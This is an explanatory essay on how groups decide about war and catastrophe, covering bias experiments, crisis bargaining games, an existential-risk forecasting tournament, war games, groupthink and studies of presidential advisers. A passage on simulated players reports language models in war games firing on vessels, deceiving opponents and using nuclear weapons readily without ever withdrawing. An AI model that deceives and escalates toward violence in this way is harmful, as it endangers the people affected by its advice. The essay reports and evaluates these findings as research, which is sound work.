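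A researcher who tests an AI adviser should record the group's answer before and after it sees the advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of human quiz teams, separates two kinds of mistake this way. A team relies on the AI too much when it abandons a right answer after seeing a wrong suggestion, and too little when it keeps a wrong answer after seeing the right one. If the advice leads a group to correct ten wrong answers and abandon ten right ones, the group's average score stays the same, but the effect could be disastrous if the abandoned answers were about whether a warning is real.

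## Experiments with groups facing war and catastrophe

Experiments on fictional crises are closer to decisions about war than experiments on choosing a job candidate, because the scenarios can include an adversary who may be bluffing and choices that could lead to deaths. The players cannot start a real war, but researchers can assign groups different structures and voting rules, which nobody can do with a president's advisers.

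### Do groups correct hawkish biases?

Some common errors of judgement make force look more attractive than it should. If groups usually corrected these errors, a president who consulted advisers would be safer than one who decided alone. Joshua Kertzer, who also worked on the study of presidential advisers described earlier, tested this with Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022). They had 3,987 respondents and compared individuals with 771 groups, 406 without a leader and 365 with one. Each of their three tasks dealt with a different bias:

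- *Loss framing.* People take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. In the textbook example, 600 lives are at stake, and "200 people will be saved" describes the same plan as "400 people will die". People who read the second version are more likely to reject the plan and gamble on saving everyone.
- *Hostile intent.* When another country does harm, people tend to assume that it meant to, even if the harm may have been an accident.
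- *An adversary's proposal.* People think worse of an offer when they believe that it came from an adversary.

Groups were about as biased as individuals, and neither groups with a leader nor groups without one significantly reduced the bias. Kertzer and his colleagues also compared the groups on four kinds of diversity. More diverse groups were about as biased as more uniform ones, and some of them more often failed to agree.

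Groups are unlikely to correct a bias that most of their members share. Suppose 45% of individuals gamble after reading about lives saved and 65% after reading about deaths, a gap of 20 percentage points. If five such people voted independently, the majority would gamble 40.7% of the time in the first case and 76.5% in the second, a gap of almost 36 points. Groups that are only as biased as individuals are therefore less biased than they would be if they had decided by independent majority vote. Discussion may have helped them, or they may have adopted one member's view, which would leave the gap at 20 points.

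The result is evidence against the emergence model, at least for these biases, because individuals' tendencies persisted in the groups. It also suggests that adding people or making the membership more varied may not be enough to stop a leader from misreading an adversary.

However, the participants were anonymous citizens who had only a short discussion. Officials with several days to decide could check whether an attack was an accident, though they might also share stronger suspicions about the adversary. The experiments compared groups with and without a leader, so they provide little evidence about procedures such as collecting written judgements or appointing a devil's advocate. One replication attempt failed, which is a reason to trust the overall pattern more than any single task's result.

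The groups may also have reduced the bias by an amount too small for the study to detect. If 406 groups are split evenly between two versions of a task and about half of them gamble, the estimate of their bias is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so researchers could easily miss the effect of a group structure that cut the bias from 20 points to 15.

Whether deadlock is a fault depends on what happens next. Deadlock prevents an attack that requires agreement, but it can also prevent a group from accepting a reasonable compromise.

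### Voting on whether to fight

Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025), in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, tested the effect of the decision rule directly. Two sides played a bluffing game modelled on crises such as the one over Cuba:

1. A coin flip makes the first side strong or weak, and only the first side learns which.
2. The first side, which faces a threat, either concedes or escalates. If it concedes, it loses some points to the other side.
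3. If the first side escalates, the second side either concedes or fights. A strong first side wins the fight and a weak one loses it, with more points at stake than in a concession.

A strong first side should always escalate, and nearly all did. It is harder to determine how often a weak first side should bluff by escalating and how often the second side should fight. The last two columns of the table give game theory's standard prediction for players who calculate perfectly.

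| Game | Points lost by conceding | First side's stake in a fight | Second side's stake in a fight | How often a weak first side should bluff | How often the second side should fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 8 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 18 | 71% | 29% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 67% | 67% |

In the first game, for example, the second side should fight just often enough that a weak opponent gains nothing by bluffing. If it fights with probability *q*, bluffing earns the weak side an average of −15*q* + 10(1 − *q*) points, while conceding earns −10. These payoffs are equal when *q* is 0.8.

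In theory these percentages are the same for a single person and for a team under any voting rule. Kim and colleagues expected real teams to differ, because members who share a goal still have private leanings, and the rule determines whose leanings count. They compared individuals with five-member teams that voted without discussion. Under majority rule, a team escalated or fought if at least three members voted for it. Under the other rule, it did so unless all five voted to concede. They call the second rule "unanimity", but it lets any one member make the team escalate or fight.

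Suppose each member of a five-person team independently votes to fight 30% of the time. The team then fights 16% of the time under majority rule, 83% if one vote is enough, and 0.2% if all five votes are needed. Kim and colleagues did not test the last rule, so their results do not show what would happen if several people had to consent to an attack.

Real members also adjust their votes to the voting rule. In 19 sessions, people recruited at two Californian universities each played up to 40 rounds, with new teammates and opponents each round. When one vote was enough, second sides fought significantly more often in all four games. Under this rule, members of weak first sides voted to escalate less often in every game, and their teams escalated significantly less often in two of the four.

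Kim and colleagues suggest that this rule magnifies the influence of the most cautious members of a weak first side. This is doubtful because a cautious member cannot stop an escalation when one vote is enough. Their mathematical model offers a better explanation. Both sides in a session used the same rule, so a weak side knew that its opponent was very likely to fight and that a bluff would probably fail. A country that changed only its own rule might get a different result, especially if its adversary did not know about the change.

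Kim and colleagues conclude that teams are "more rational" than individuals, because teams' choices depended more strongly on which option would earn more points. But a team can respond more strongly to the stakes and still make more mistakes. Their statistical estimates imply these chances of escalating or fighting:

| Who decides | Fighting is 5 points worse than conceding | Both are equally good | Fighting is 5 points better |
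|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 34% | 51% | 68% |
| Five people, majority rule | 22% | 44% | 68% |
| Five people, one vote is enough | 61% | 82% | 93% |

Teams that decided by majority vote did better than individuals because they fought less often when fighting was a mistake and just as often when it was not. Teams in which one vote was enough to fight rarely missed a good opportunity to do so, but they also fought nearly twice as often as individuals when they should have conceded.

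The standard theory fitted the choices of weak first sides and second sides worse than the assumption that everyone tossed a coin. In 21 of 24 combinations of game, role and voting arrangement, the model with private leanings was right about whether players would fight more or less often than the standard theory predicts. This is good evidence that researchers should not treat a government as a single calculating person.

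Applying the numbers to a real crisis is riskier. A point was worth 20 cents, so a player could lose at most $4 in a round. Members also could not talk. Kim and colleagues review earlier jury-voting experiments in which the difference between majority and unanimity rules shrank after members took a straw poll or talked. Most of the significance tests also treat each decision as independent, although the same people made many decisions and only five sessions used the one-vote rule, so the results are less certain than they look.

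### Four months of argument about catastrophe

Another experiment asked people about real dangers and gave them months to argue. Tournaments such as the one the Good Judgment Project won reward accuracy, but a forecast about 2100 can't be scored until then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such questions is slow and that short-term substitutes are hard to find.

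The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, offered money for persuading others and for predicting what they would say. Its 169 participants included 89 specialists in subjects such as AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons, and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described teams that would mix the two groups and write explanations meant to persuade others. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked with members of their own group, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

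*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the institute's summary of the results, gives these median estimates for the period to 2100:

| | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. Even among the most active participants, few people changed their minds.

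Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed, particularly on long-term questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

The procedure may also have contributed to the failure to agree. Participants who commented on the announcement described teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and replies that took more than a week. One wanted calls in which people could examine each other's assumptions. Another commenter noted that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These are a few people's recollections and explanations, but they suggest that stubbornness was not the only cause. Everyone took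 part in the discussion, so the tournament had no comparison group to show what would have happened without it.

Expertise does not fully explain the gap between the two groups either. About 42% of the specialists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about human extinction. Specialists who already thought the risks were high may also have been more willing to spend months on the tournament.

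Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the answers to 38 of the 172 questions, all short-term, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). Specialists answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but neither did better than simply assuming that nothing would change, or assuming that current trends would continue. Those assumptions did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen.

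The specialists were less wrong about AI. Across four measures of progress, they had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. One measure was whether an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025. But all four results reflect AI improving faster than expected, so they are not independent tests. The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on clean technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

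The most useful result for a decision body is that the median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. In a bell curve, an improvement of that size would move an average participant ahead of about 84% of the others. A panel can therefore gain from members who disagree, even if they never persuade one another, as long as somebody combines their estimates.

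People's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought the century would be, so these results don't settle which group to believe about extinction. If a government replaced a panel of superforecasters with specialists, its estimate of extinction risk might rise from 1% to 6%, with no good evidence yet that the new figure was more accurate.

The format of the question may affect estimates even more than the choice of panel. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities. A committee should still check whether its estimate changes with the format.

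A later project with 22 people tried to make the disagreement about AI easier to resolve. The worried participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. A committee that cannot agree on a distant risk could do the same, since its members may still agree on what evidence would change their minds.

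### War games with experts

In a war game, people act as a government would in a fictional crisis. Unlike the voting experiment, this lets experienced people discuss a realistic problem. In 2018 the political scientist Reid Pauly published a study of declassified American political-military games from 1958 to 1972. The officials and other experts who played them were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even in a fictional crisis.

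In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled game with 214 people from the armed forces, intelligence, government and universities, divided into 48 teams. Each team advised the president about a confrontation near Taiwan between an American aircraft carrier group and small Chinese militia vessels. In the first round, teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second round's scenario, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. Teams then recommended what to do next.

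Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate. Only China's attitude affected the experts' recommendations. Teams tended to be consistent. Of those that acted aggressively in the first round, 94% did so again in the second, compared with 65% of those that had tried to calm the situation.

These results show what experts chose but not how good their choices were, because Lamparth and colleagues deliberately gave the game no best answer. They also did not randomly assign teams different procedures or kinds of member. Testing a reform would require both a way to score decisions and random assignment. That would take many more experts, who are busy and expensive, so researchers may be tempted to have AI systems play instead.

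### Can simulated players replace them?

Lamparth and colleagues gave the same game to three of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each model played 80 games on its own. In each game, it invented six players with backgrounds like those of the real experts, wrote their discussion, and chose the team's actions.

GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 available actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means that the difference in how often the models and the experts chose an action was not statistically significant. This standard is loose, because with 48 real teams and 80 simulated ones, the rates for an action that teams choose about half the time could differ by almost 18 percentage points and still count as a match.

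Counting matches also treats every action as equally important, so a simulation that gets many minor actions right may score well even if it is wrong about the one that starts a war. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but it was more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels. It fired more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

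The models were worst at simulating how a team's membership affects its decisions, which is what matters most for research on composition. Lamparth and colleagues described every member of some teams as a strict pacifist and every member of others as an aggressive sociopath, and found no statistically significant difference in what the teams did. Changing the players' professions, ages and genders made no significant difference either. Anyone who used these models to compare two kinds of committee would probably conclude that membership doesn't matter, even if it does in real committees.

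The models were little better for studying process. Their simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions required them to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Such a simulation cannot show whether dissent improves decisions. Longer simulated discussions also led to more aggressive choices, so the results depended partly on the discussion length the researchers chose.

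These models are now old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable ones to write better discussions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models deceived their opponents and reasoned about what they were thinking. They also used nuclear weapons readily, although all-out strategic attacks were rare. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

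Payne's results look very different from the reluctance that Pauly found, but the contrast is only suggestive because the scenarios, rules and period also differed. Individual models played the leaders in Payne's simulations, so the results do not show how a group of advisers would behave. Payne considers simulation useful only if researchers calibrate it against what they know of human reasoning.

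The language of the instructions may also be a problem. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's simulations were in English, and asks whether the cultural associations of other languages could make a model more restrained. If translating a briefing into Japanese changed the recommendation, a researcher would have to explain which version represented the real officials.

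More runs would not solve these problems, because even ten thousand simulated games would give a very precise estimate of a model's behavior without reducing the uncertainty about how people would act.

Simulated players therefore cannot yet replace a real body in a test of composition or process. A researcher who wants to use a newer model should first repeat the comparison of pacifists and sociopaths, then test whether the model can predict a difference between two kinds of human team without being given the results. Even a model that fails these tests can help prepare a game for real experts, for example by exposing a confusing briefing or an option that nobody would choose. If a government or company takes advice from the model, however, the model is a real participant, and its tendency to escalate is direct evidence about the advice the body will receive.

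## Reading the record of real crises

Leaders in a real crisis know that people may die because of their decisions, and no game can reproduce that knowledge. But nobody has assigned advisers or procedures to presidents at random, so a pattern in the historical record usually has several possible causes.

### Groupthink and two decisions about Cuba

In April 1961, three months after taking office, President Kennedy approved a CIA plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and start an uprising against Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. In October 1962 Kennedy and many of the same advisers learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. After thirteen days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them.

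The psychologist Irving Janis, in *Groupthink*, proposed that friendliness and team spirit in a policy-making group increase the danger that its members will stop thinking critically for themselves. Shared values and the stress of a crisis add to the pressure to agree. Esser, in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of research on the theory, sets out its parts, which form a chain:

1. *Conditions.* The group is close-knit and cut off from outsiders, its leader is not impartial, and it has no methodical procedure.
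2. *Symptoms of groupthink.* There are eight. For example, members feel invulnerable, keep their doubts to themselves, put pressure on anyone who disagrees and mistake silence for consent.
3. *Symptoms of poor decision making.* There are seven, such as considering few options and making no plan for failure.

Janis used the Bay of Pigs as an example of groupthink and the Cuban missile crisis as an example of a group avoiding it. Much of the Bay of Pigs record fits his account. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, objected to the invasion in private memos but said little in the meetings, and later regretted his silence. The group expected the exiles to escape to the mountains if the landing failed, although about 80 miles of swamp and jungle separated the mountains from the landing site. The CIA officials who promoted the plan also judged its chances of success.

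In 1962, according to people who took part, Kennedy asked his advisers to consider the whole problem instead of speaking for their departments. He stayed away from some meetings so they would talk freely, and he had subgroups write competing plans and criticise each other's work.

The comparison is appealing because so many of the people were the same. But a lot besides the procedure had changed.

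| | Bay of Pigs, 1961 | Missile crisis, 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's time as president | Three months | 21 months, with one failure in Cuba to learn from |
| Starting point | A plan that the CIA had begun under the previous president | No plan for this situation |
| Membership | Allen Dulles headed the CIA and General Lyman Lemnitzer chaired the Joint Chiefs | New people held both posts, and Robert Kennedy and a former ambassador to Moscow had important roles |
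| Cost of a mistake | Defeat and embarrassment | Possibly nuclear war |
| The opponent's options | Castro had to fight or lose power | Khrushchev could withdraw in return for concessions |

Any of these differences could have contributed to the better result. George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, thought that mutual fear of nuclear war was the main reason American and Soviet forces never fought each other in their confrontations over Cuba, Berlin and elsewhere. If so, the missile crisis might have ended peacefully even with a worse procedure.

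The Cuban missile crisis might also have ended in war with the same procedure. Blanton, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, describes dangers that top officials mostly didn't know about and could not control, so good advice in the White House could do little about them. On 27 October, American fighters armed with nuclear missiles took off from Alaska to protect a spy plane that had strayed over Siberia. Near Cuba, the Soviet submarine B-59 was carrying a nuclear torpedo while American ships tried to force it to the surface.

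Kennedy's own judgement is another possible explanation. The tapes of the meetings show that he was more willing than most of his advisers to trade American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. He then privately promised Moscow that he would remove the missiles from Turkey, and kept this from most of the group. Writing for History News Network, a historian who listened to the tapes credits Kennedy's political and intellectual skills with avoiding war. If that is right, the missile crisis is better evidence for the leader model than for the benefits of a careful group procedure.

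Researchers have rarely tested groupthink as a whole. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* attributes this partly to the large number of variables, which would require very large experiments. In 1979 the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared leaders' public statements in some of Janis's good and bad cases. As the theory predicts, leaders in the groupthink cases described the issues more simply and spoke more favourably of the United States and its allies. Contrary to the theory, they didn't stereotype their opponents more. Aldag, a longstanding critic, quotes his and Sally Fuller's 1998 conclusion that a quarter of a century had produced virtually no support for the phenomenon.

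That verdict applies to the whole sequence from team spirit to disaster. Some steps have better support. The experiments on dissent described earlier found that groups whose members all start with the same wrong view rarely correct it. The claim that being close-knit causes the trouble has the weakest support.

### Counting defects in nineteen crises

More cases should make it easier to separate procedure from luck. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined how American presidents handled 19 crises between 1945 and 1975. For each crisis they looked for seven defects:

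- considering too few options
- overlooking important objectives
- failing to examine the costs and risks of the preferred option
- searching poorly for information
- interpreting the available information in a biased way
- failing to reconsider options that the group had rejected earlier
- failing to plan how to carry out the decision and what to do if it went wrong

Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected America's vital interests and the level of international conflict. Crises in which the decision-making had more defects tended to end worse on both ratings.

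Luck makes a result like this harder to find, because a bad procedure is sometimes followed by a good outcome, and vice versa. The correlation is therefore some evidence that process matters, but 19 cases are too few to show how much. With so few cases, a correlation has to be at least 0.46 to be statistically significant. Even if the correlation in the 19 crises were 0.5, the plausible range for the true value (the 95% confidence interval) would run from 0.06, a trivial relationship, to 0.78, a very strong one.

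A more serious problem is that historians write about crises after learning how they ended. They look for mistakes to explain a failure, but they may not think to ask what was wrong with the meetings before a success. Suppose that every crisis involved three of the seven defects. If historians uncover 80% of the defects in failures and 40% of those in successes, a researcher who relies on their books will count an average of 2.4 defects in failures and 1.2 in successes. The study would find a relationship between defects and failure even if procedure had no effect. Having outside experts rate the outcomes does not solve this, because the bias is in how the histories describe the meetings.

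This resembles the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey demonstrated with medical decisions, but here it can affect which facts the researcher finds as well as how the researcher judges them. The word "groupthink" may make this bias worse. According to *Beyond Fiasco*, Janis chose the name to echo George Orwell and to sound bad. People are more likely to look for something with such a name when they already know a decision failed.

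The Cuban missile crisis shows how much an account of a crisis can depend on its sources. According to a bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (2024), Schlesinger, later Kennedy's biographer, praised the president's management of the crisis as "brilliantly controlled". Later documents, and conferences where former officials had to face the evidence, contradicted much of that account.

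Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, used this kind of evidence against Herek and his co-authors. He re-examined the missile crisis, the best documented of their cases, and argued that their sources looked incomplete given what scholars had since learned. He thought this cast doubt on both their conclusions and their criteria for a good process. The new material included transcripts of the meetings, which Welch and Blight had introduced to other scholars in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied to Welch in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

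Researchers could certainly disagree about how to code the crisis. The New York Review of Books quotes McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, as recalling that nobody considered in September what to do if the Soviet Union ignored American warnings. He called this "a failure of foresight". A researcher could count it as a lack of contingency planning, or leave it out because it happened before the crisis began. Bundy thought the failure made Kennedy's decision, reached after only a few days, more impressive.

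One such choice can change the result of a small study. Suppose the correlation between defects and bad outcomes is 0.50, and the missile crisis is 1.5 standard deviations below average on both. If a researcher recodes it as having half a standard deviation more defects than average, the correlation falls to 0.36, which is no longer statistically significant with 19 cases. If the sources for the missile crisis, the best documented case, were incomplete, those for the other 18 were probably no better.

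### Later studies with more cases

Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. They separated the influence of the situation (such as stress and lack of time), the structure of the group, and how the group processed information. Twenty-one outside experts rated the decisions' effects on national interests and international conflict.

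Both the structure of the group and its handling of information were significantly related to outcomes. The situation had little relationship with outcomes or with how well groups processed information. This gives reformers some evidence that lack of time did not cause both poor procedure and poor outcomes, because it should then have been more strongly related to both. And if stress does not usually ruin a group's procedure, leaders may be able to keep to a good one in a crisis. But no president in those years had to decide within ten minutes whether to launch nuclear weapons, so the result is weak evidence about that case.

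Schafer and Crichlow (2010), in *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, extended the work to 39 cases from nine administrations. They also examined the decision to invade Iraq in 2003. They concluded that leaders' psychological characteristics affect how well their groups process information, and that appointments and group structure set an administration's course before it discusses any particular issue. If this is right, a study of meetings alone starts too late.

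These results support Herek and his co-authors, but the main problem remains because Schafer and Crichlow coded the process from case studies whose authors usually knew the outcome. The two studies also come from the same researchers and use a similar approach, so they would probably share any bias. With 39 cases, a correlation still has to reach about 0.32 to be significant, so small studies that find significant relationships tend to exaggerate them.

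*Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (Keller, Yang and James, 2022) avoided another problem, selecting only famous cases, by coding every American case in the International Crisis Behavior dataset, an existing collection of crises from around the world. After adjustment for the setting of the conflict and the difference in power between the two sides, leaders' traits, the structure of the advisory group and the political context still affected how severe American violence was and how central it was to the response.

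This is evidence against the emergence model. But Keller and colleagues measured violence rather than the quality of decisions, and using less force is not always better.

### What the advisers' leanings changed

Studying meetings instead of crises provides far more data. Jost and colleagues tested their three models on 2,685 presidential meetings held between 1947 and 1988. About 29% were formal meetings of the National Security Council, and the rest were informal. The records contain 104,504 remarks by 1,134 people.

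Jost and colleagues could not ask these people how they felt about using force, so they estimated it in three steps:

1. They took Cold War surveys of American foreign policy leaders and averaged each person's answers to 15 questions, for example about using force to contain communism. This gave each person a hawkishness score.
2. They trained a statistical model to predict the score from gender, decade of birth, education, political party, and military, combat and diplomatic experience.
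3. They applied the model to the biographies of the people in the meetings. They also adjusted for the parties' changing positions, since Democrats became less hawkish during the period and Republicans more so.

This method avoids the circularity of calling people hawks because they recommended force in a meeting, then finding that hawks recommended force. But two advisers with the same background get nearly the same score even if one is much more cautious. Random errors of this kind would usually make a real effect look smaller. The scores may also reflect other things that go with a military career, such as technical knowledge, although Jost and colleagues adjusted for participants' experience and for how many came from each department.

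The estimates predicted what advisers recommended. In a sample of 425 meetings, advisers who were more hawkish than 80% of participants were 72% more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than advisers who were more hawkish than 20%. Presidents also seemed to want advice. In another sample, about a third of their remarks asked for information or opinions, and 64% of the meetings included some disagreement.

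The presidents made 950 decisions about adversaries in these meetings, of which 702 were conflictual (anything from a threat to the use of force) and 248 were cooperative. Jost and colleagues averaged the advisers' hawkishness in each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more. The expected number of conflictual decisions was more than three times as high with the most hawkish group of advisers as with the most dovish. The president's own hawkishness had no clear relationship with the decisions, but with only eight presidents this is weak evidence that leaders' leanings don't matter.

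A realistic reform could not achieve an effect as large as the difference between the two extremes. In the study's type of statistical model, each equal step in hawkishness multiplies the expected number of decisions by the same factor. If the full range triples that number, a quarter of the range increases it by about 32% (3^0.25 = 1.32), and a tenth by about 12%. Replacing one adviser would probably have an effect closer to 12%.

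### Did the advisers cause the decisions?

A president who already wants a confrontation might surround himself with hawks. Jost and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways.

Because presidents may appoint like-minded advisers, the study compared meetings within the same presidency. Advisers' hawkishness varied enough to allow this, with 82% to 96% of the variation occurring within presidencies rather than between them.

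A president can invite different people when he wants a different answer, so comparing meetings under one president does not isolate the effect of who attends. Jost and colleagues therefore adjusted for the topics under discussion. They also repeated the analysis of formal meetings using only the council's principal members, who have to attend. Finally, they looked beyond the meetings, at whether the United States was involved in more military disputes in months when its principal officials were more hawkish. The relationship held in each analysis.

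Hawks might also speak more after an attack, when any president would be more willing to use force. Jost and colleagues adjusted for the number of military challenges the United States had faced in the previous five years, but that adjustment would not fully account for an attack the day before a meeting. The analyses that used only the principal officials are less open to this objection, because those officials stay in their posts from one month to the next.

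A decision can change even who the principal officials are. In April 1980 Cyrus Vance, President Carter's Secretary of State and one of the doves in the study, resigned over Carter's decision to send a military mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, so the decision to use force made the group more hawkish. One resignation could not produce the whole pattern, but a president who plans to take a harder line could also replace officials in advance. The study is strong evidence that advisers' leanings are correlated with decisions, and fairly good evidence that they help cause them.

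It does not show which decisions were better. The main measure counts conflictual decisions, so a blockade of Cuba and an air strike would count the same, though Kennedy's advisers spent days arguing over which to choose. A second measure subtracts cooperative decisions, but cooperation can also be a mistake. A group may use force more often without being any better at telling real threats from false alarms, much as the panel rejected more experiments of every kind.

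The data also leave out meetings the president did not attend, so this study cannot test one of the procedures Janis's supporters most admire, Kennedy's practice of staying away so that advisers would speak freely.

### Can experienced advisers make up for an inexperienced president?

Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, looks at something closer to decision quality: how well leaders judge the risks of a war and what they do to reduce them. Saunders compares a president with someone who hires a specialist and has to judge whether the work is good. She argues that inexperience can make this harder in three ways:

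- *Checking.* An inexperienced president does not know which questions to ask, and advisers who expect no hard questions examine their own plans less carefully.
- *Delegation.* Advisers gain more power, which can make them overconfident, and they gather information mainly about the options they already favour.
- *Disagreement.* A well-known dissenter can make an inexperienced president look weak, so the president may sideline that person. Advisers may also make their proposals sound more certain than they are.

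Her main test is the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. George H. W. Bush had been ambassador to the United Nations, envoy to China, head of the CIA and vice president. His son George W. Bush had almost no experience of foreign policy. Yet several advisers served both men. During the first war, Dick Cheney was Secretary of Defense and Colin Powell was chairman of the Joint Chiefs. By the second, Cheney was vice president and Powell was Secretary of State.

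In October 1990, before a briefing for the elder Bush, Cheney and Powell questioned the attack plan in detail. Cheney decided that an attack would be very risky with the forces then available, and that the president needed to understand this. Bush asked many questions and reached a similar conclusion. In March 2003, the younger Bush asked General Tommy Franks about plans for Iraq after the invasion. Franks replied that "lord mayors" would take charge in the major cities and towns. The answer seemed to satisfy Bush, and there was little further discussion.

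The advisers changed less between these two cases than between the Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis. The comparison also counts against Janis's main principle. Saunders notes that the elder Bush's advisers were more close-knit, and Powell complained that their friendliness made it hard to argue against using force. The younger Bush's advisers were bitter rivals, but they planned worse for the war's aftermath. Friendly relations may therefore matter less than whether the person in charge can spot a weak plan.

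However, the two wars differed in important ways. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made inaction seem more dangerous. Donald Rumsfeld, who controlled much of the planning in 2003, had not been part of the earlier team. In 1991 the United States could stop once Iraqi troops had left Kuwait, whereas an invasion meant to remove Saddam Hussein required a plan for governing Iraq. Saunders acknowledges several differences but argues that they don't fully explain why the administration examined the risks so poorly. Many of the details come from journalists' books, and most of the books about 2003 appeared after the occupation had gone wrong.

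Saunders also notes that by 2007, when the younger Bush sent more troops to Iraq, he questioned his advisers more, listened to outside experts and overruled powerful opponents of the plan. Although this comparison follows the same president, his situation had changed too. He had gained experience, but he had also watched his earlier strategy fail, as Kennedy had before the missile crisis, and either could have made him more careful.

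Jost and colleagues tested a related idea on the meetings in their data and found that advisers' hawkishness was about as strongly related to decisions under experienced presidents as under inexperienced ones. This weakens the case that experience protects a president from hawks' influence. It does not refute Saunders, because an experienced president might follow the same advice but insist on a better plan for carrying it out. Eight presidents are also too few for a precise test.

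Saunders thinks that better advisers cannot fully compensate for a weak leader. If she is right, a reform that required presidents to consult experienced officials would help some presidents much more than others, and its average effect could hide the cases in which it fails.

### Signs of a misleading study

The difficulty of a crisis can also confound most comparisons of process and outcome. An easy crisis may give the group enough time and reliable information to follow a good procedure, and may also be more likely to end well whatever the group does.

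Suppose that 50 crises are easy and 50 are hard. Easy ones end well 80% of the time and hard ones 40% of the time, regardless of procedure. Leaders use a good procedure in 40 of the easy crises but only 20 of the hard ones. The share that end well is then:

- good procedure: (40 × 80% + 20 × 40%) ÷ 60 = 67%
- poor procedure: (10 × 80% + 30 × 40%) ÷ 40 = 50%

The good procedure appears to add 17 percentage points even though it has no effect. Schafer and Crichlow's weak results for stress and time pressure are somewhat reassuring, but a crisis can be hard for other reasons, such as an opponent who cannot back down. The opposite bias is also possible. Leaders may take the most care in the most dangerous crises, as Kennedy seems to have done in 1962, which would make a helpful procedure look useless.

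The table gives signs of this and other faults that a reader can look for in a historical study.

| Fault | What it can do | Sign in a study |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight in coding | Make the procedure behind a failure look worse than it was | The people coding the process knew the outcome, or scores change when they use only documents from before the outcome |
| Easy crises permit good process | Give a procedure credit for an easy problem | The study does not measure difficulty, or the benefit disappears among equally difficult crises |
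| Leaders choose their advisers | Give advisers credit for what the leader already wanted | The relationship is strong for invited guests but disappears for officials who must attend |
| Famous cases | Exaggerate the role of dramatic mistakes | The researchers chose the crises themselves instead of taking every case on an existing list |
| Direction mistaken for quality | Make a body look wiser because it is more cautious, or more forceful | The study counts threats or violence without asking whether they were justified by what leaders knew |

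## Evidence from judges, central banks and scientific panels

Presidents choose their advisers, so it is hard to tell whether the advisers changed a decision or already shared the president's view. Some other bodies avoid this problem because chance or an outsider determines their members or rules. Researchers call this a *natural experiment*.

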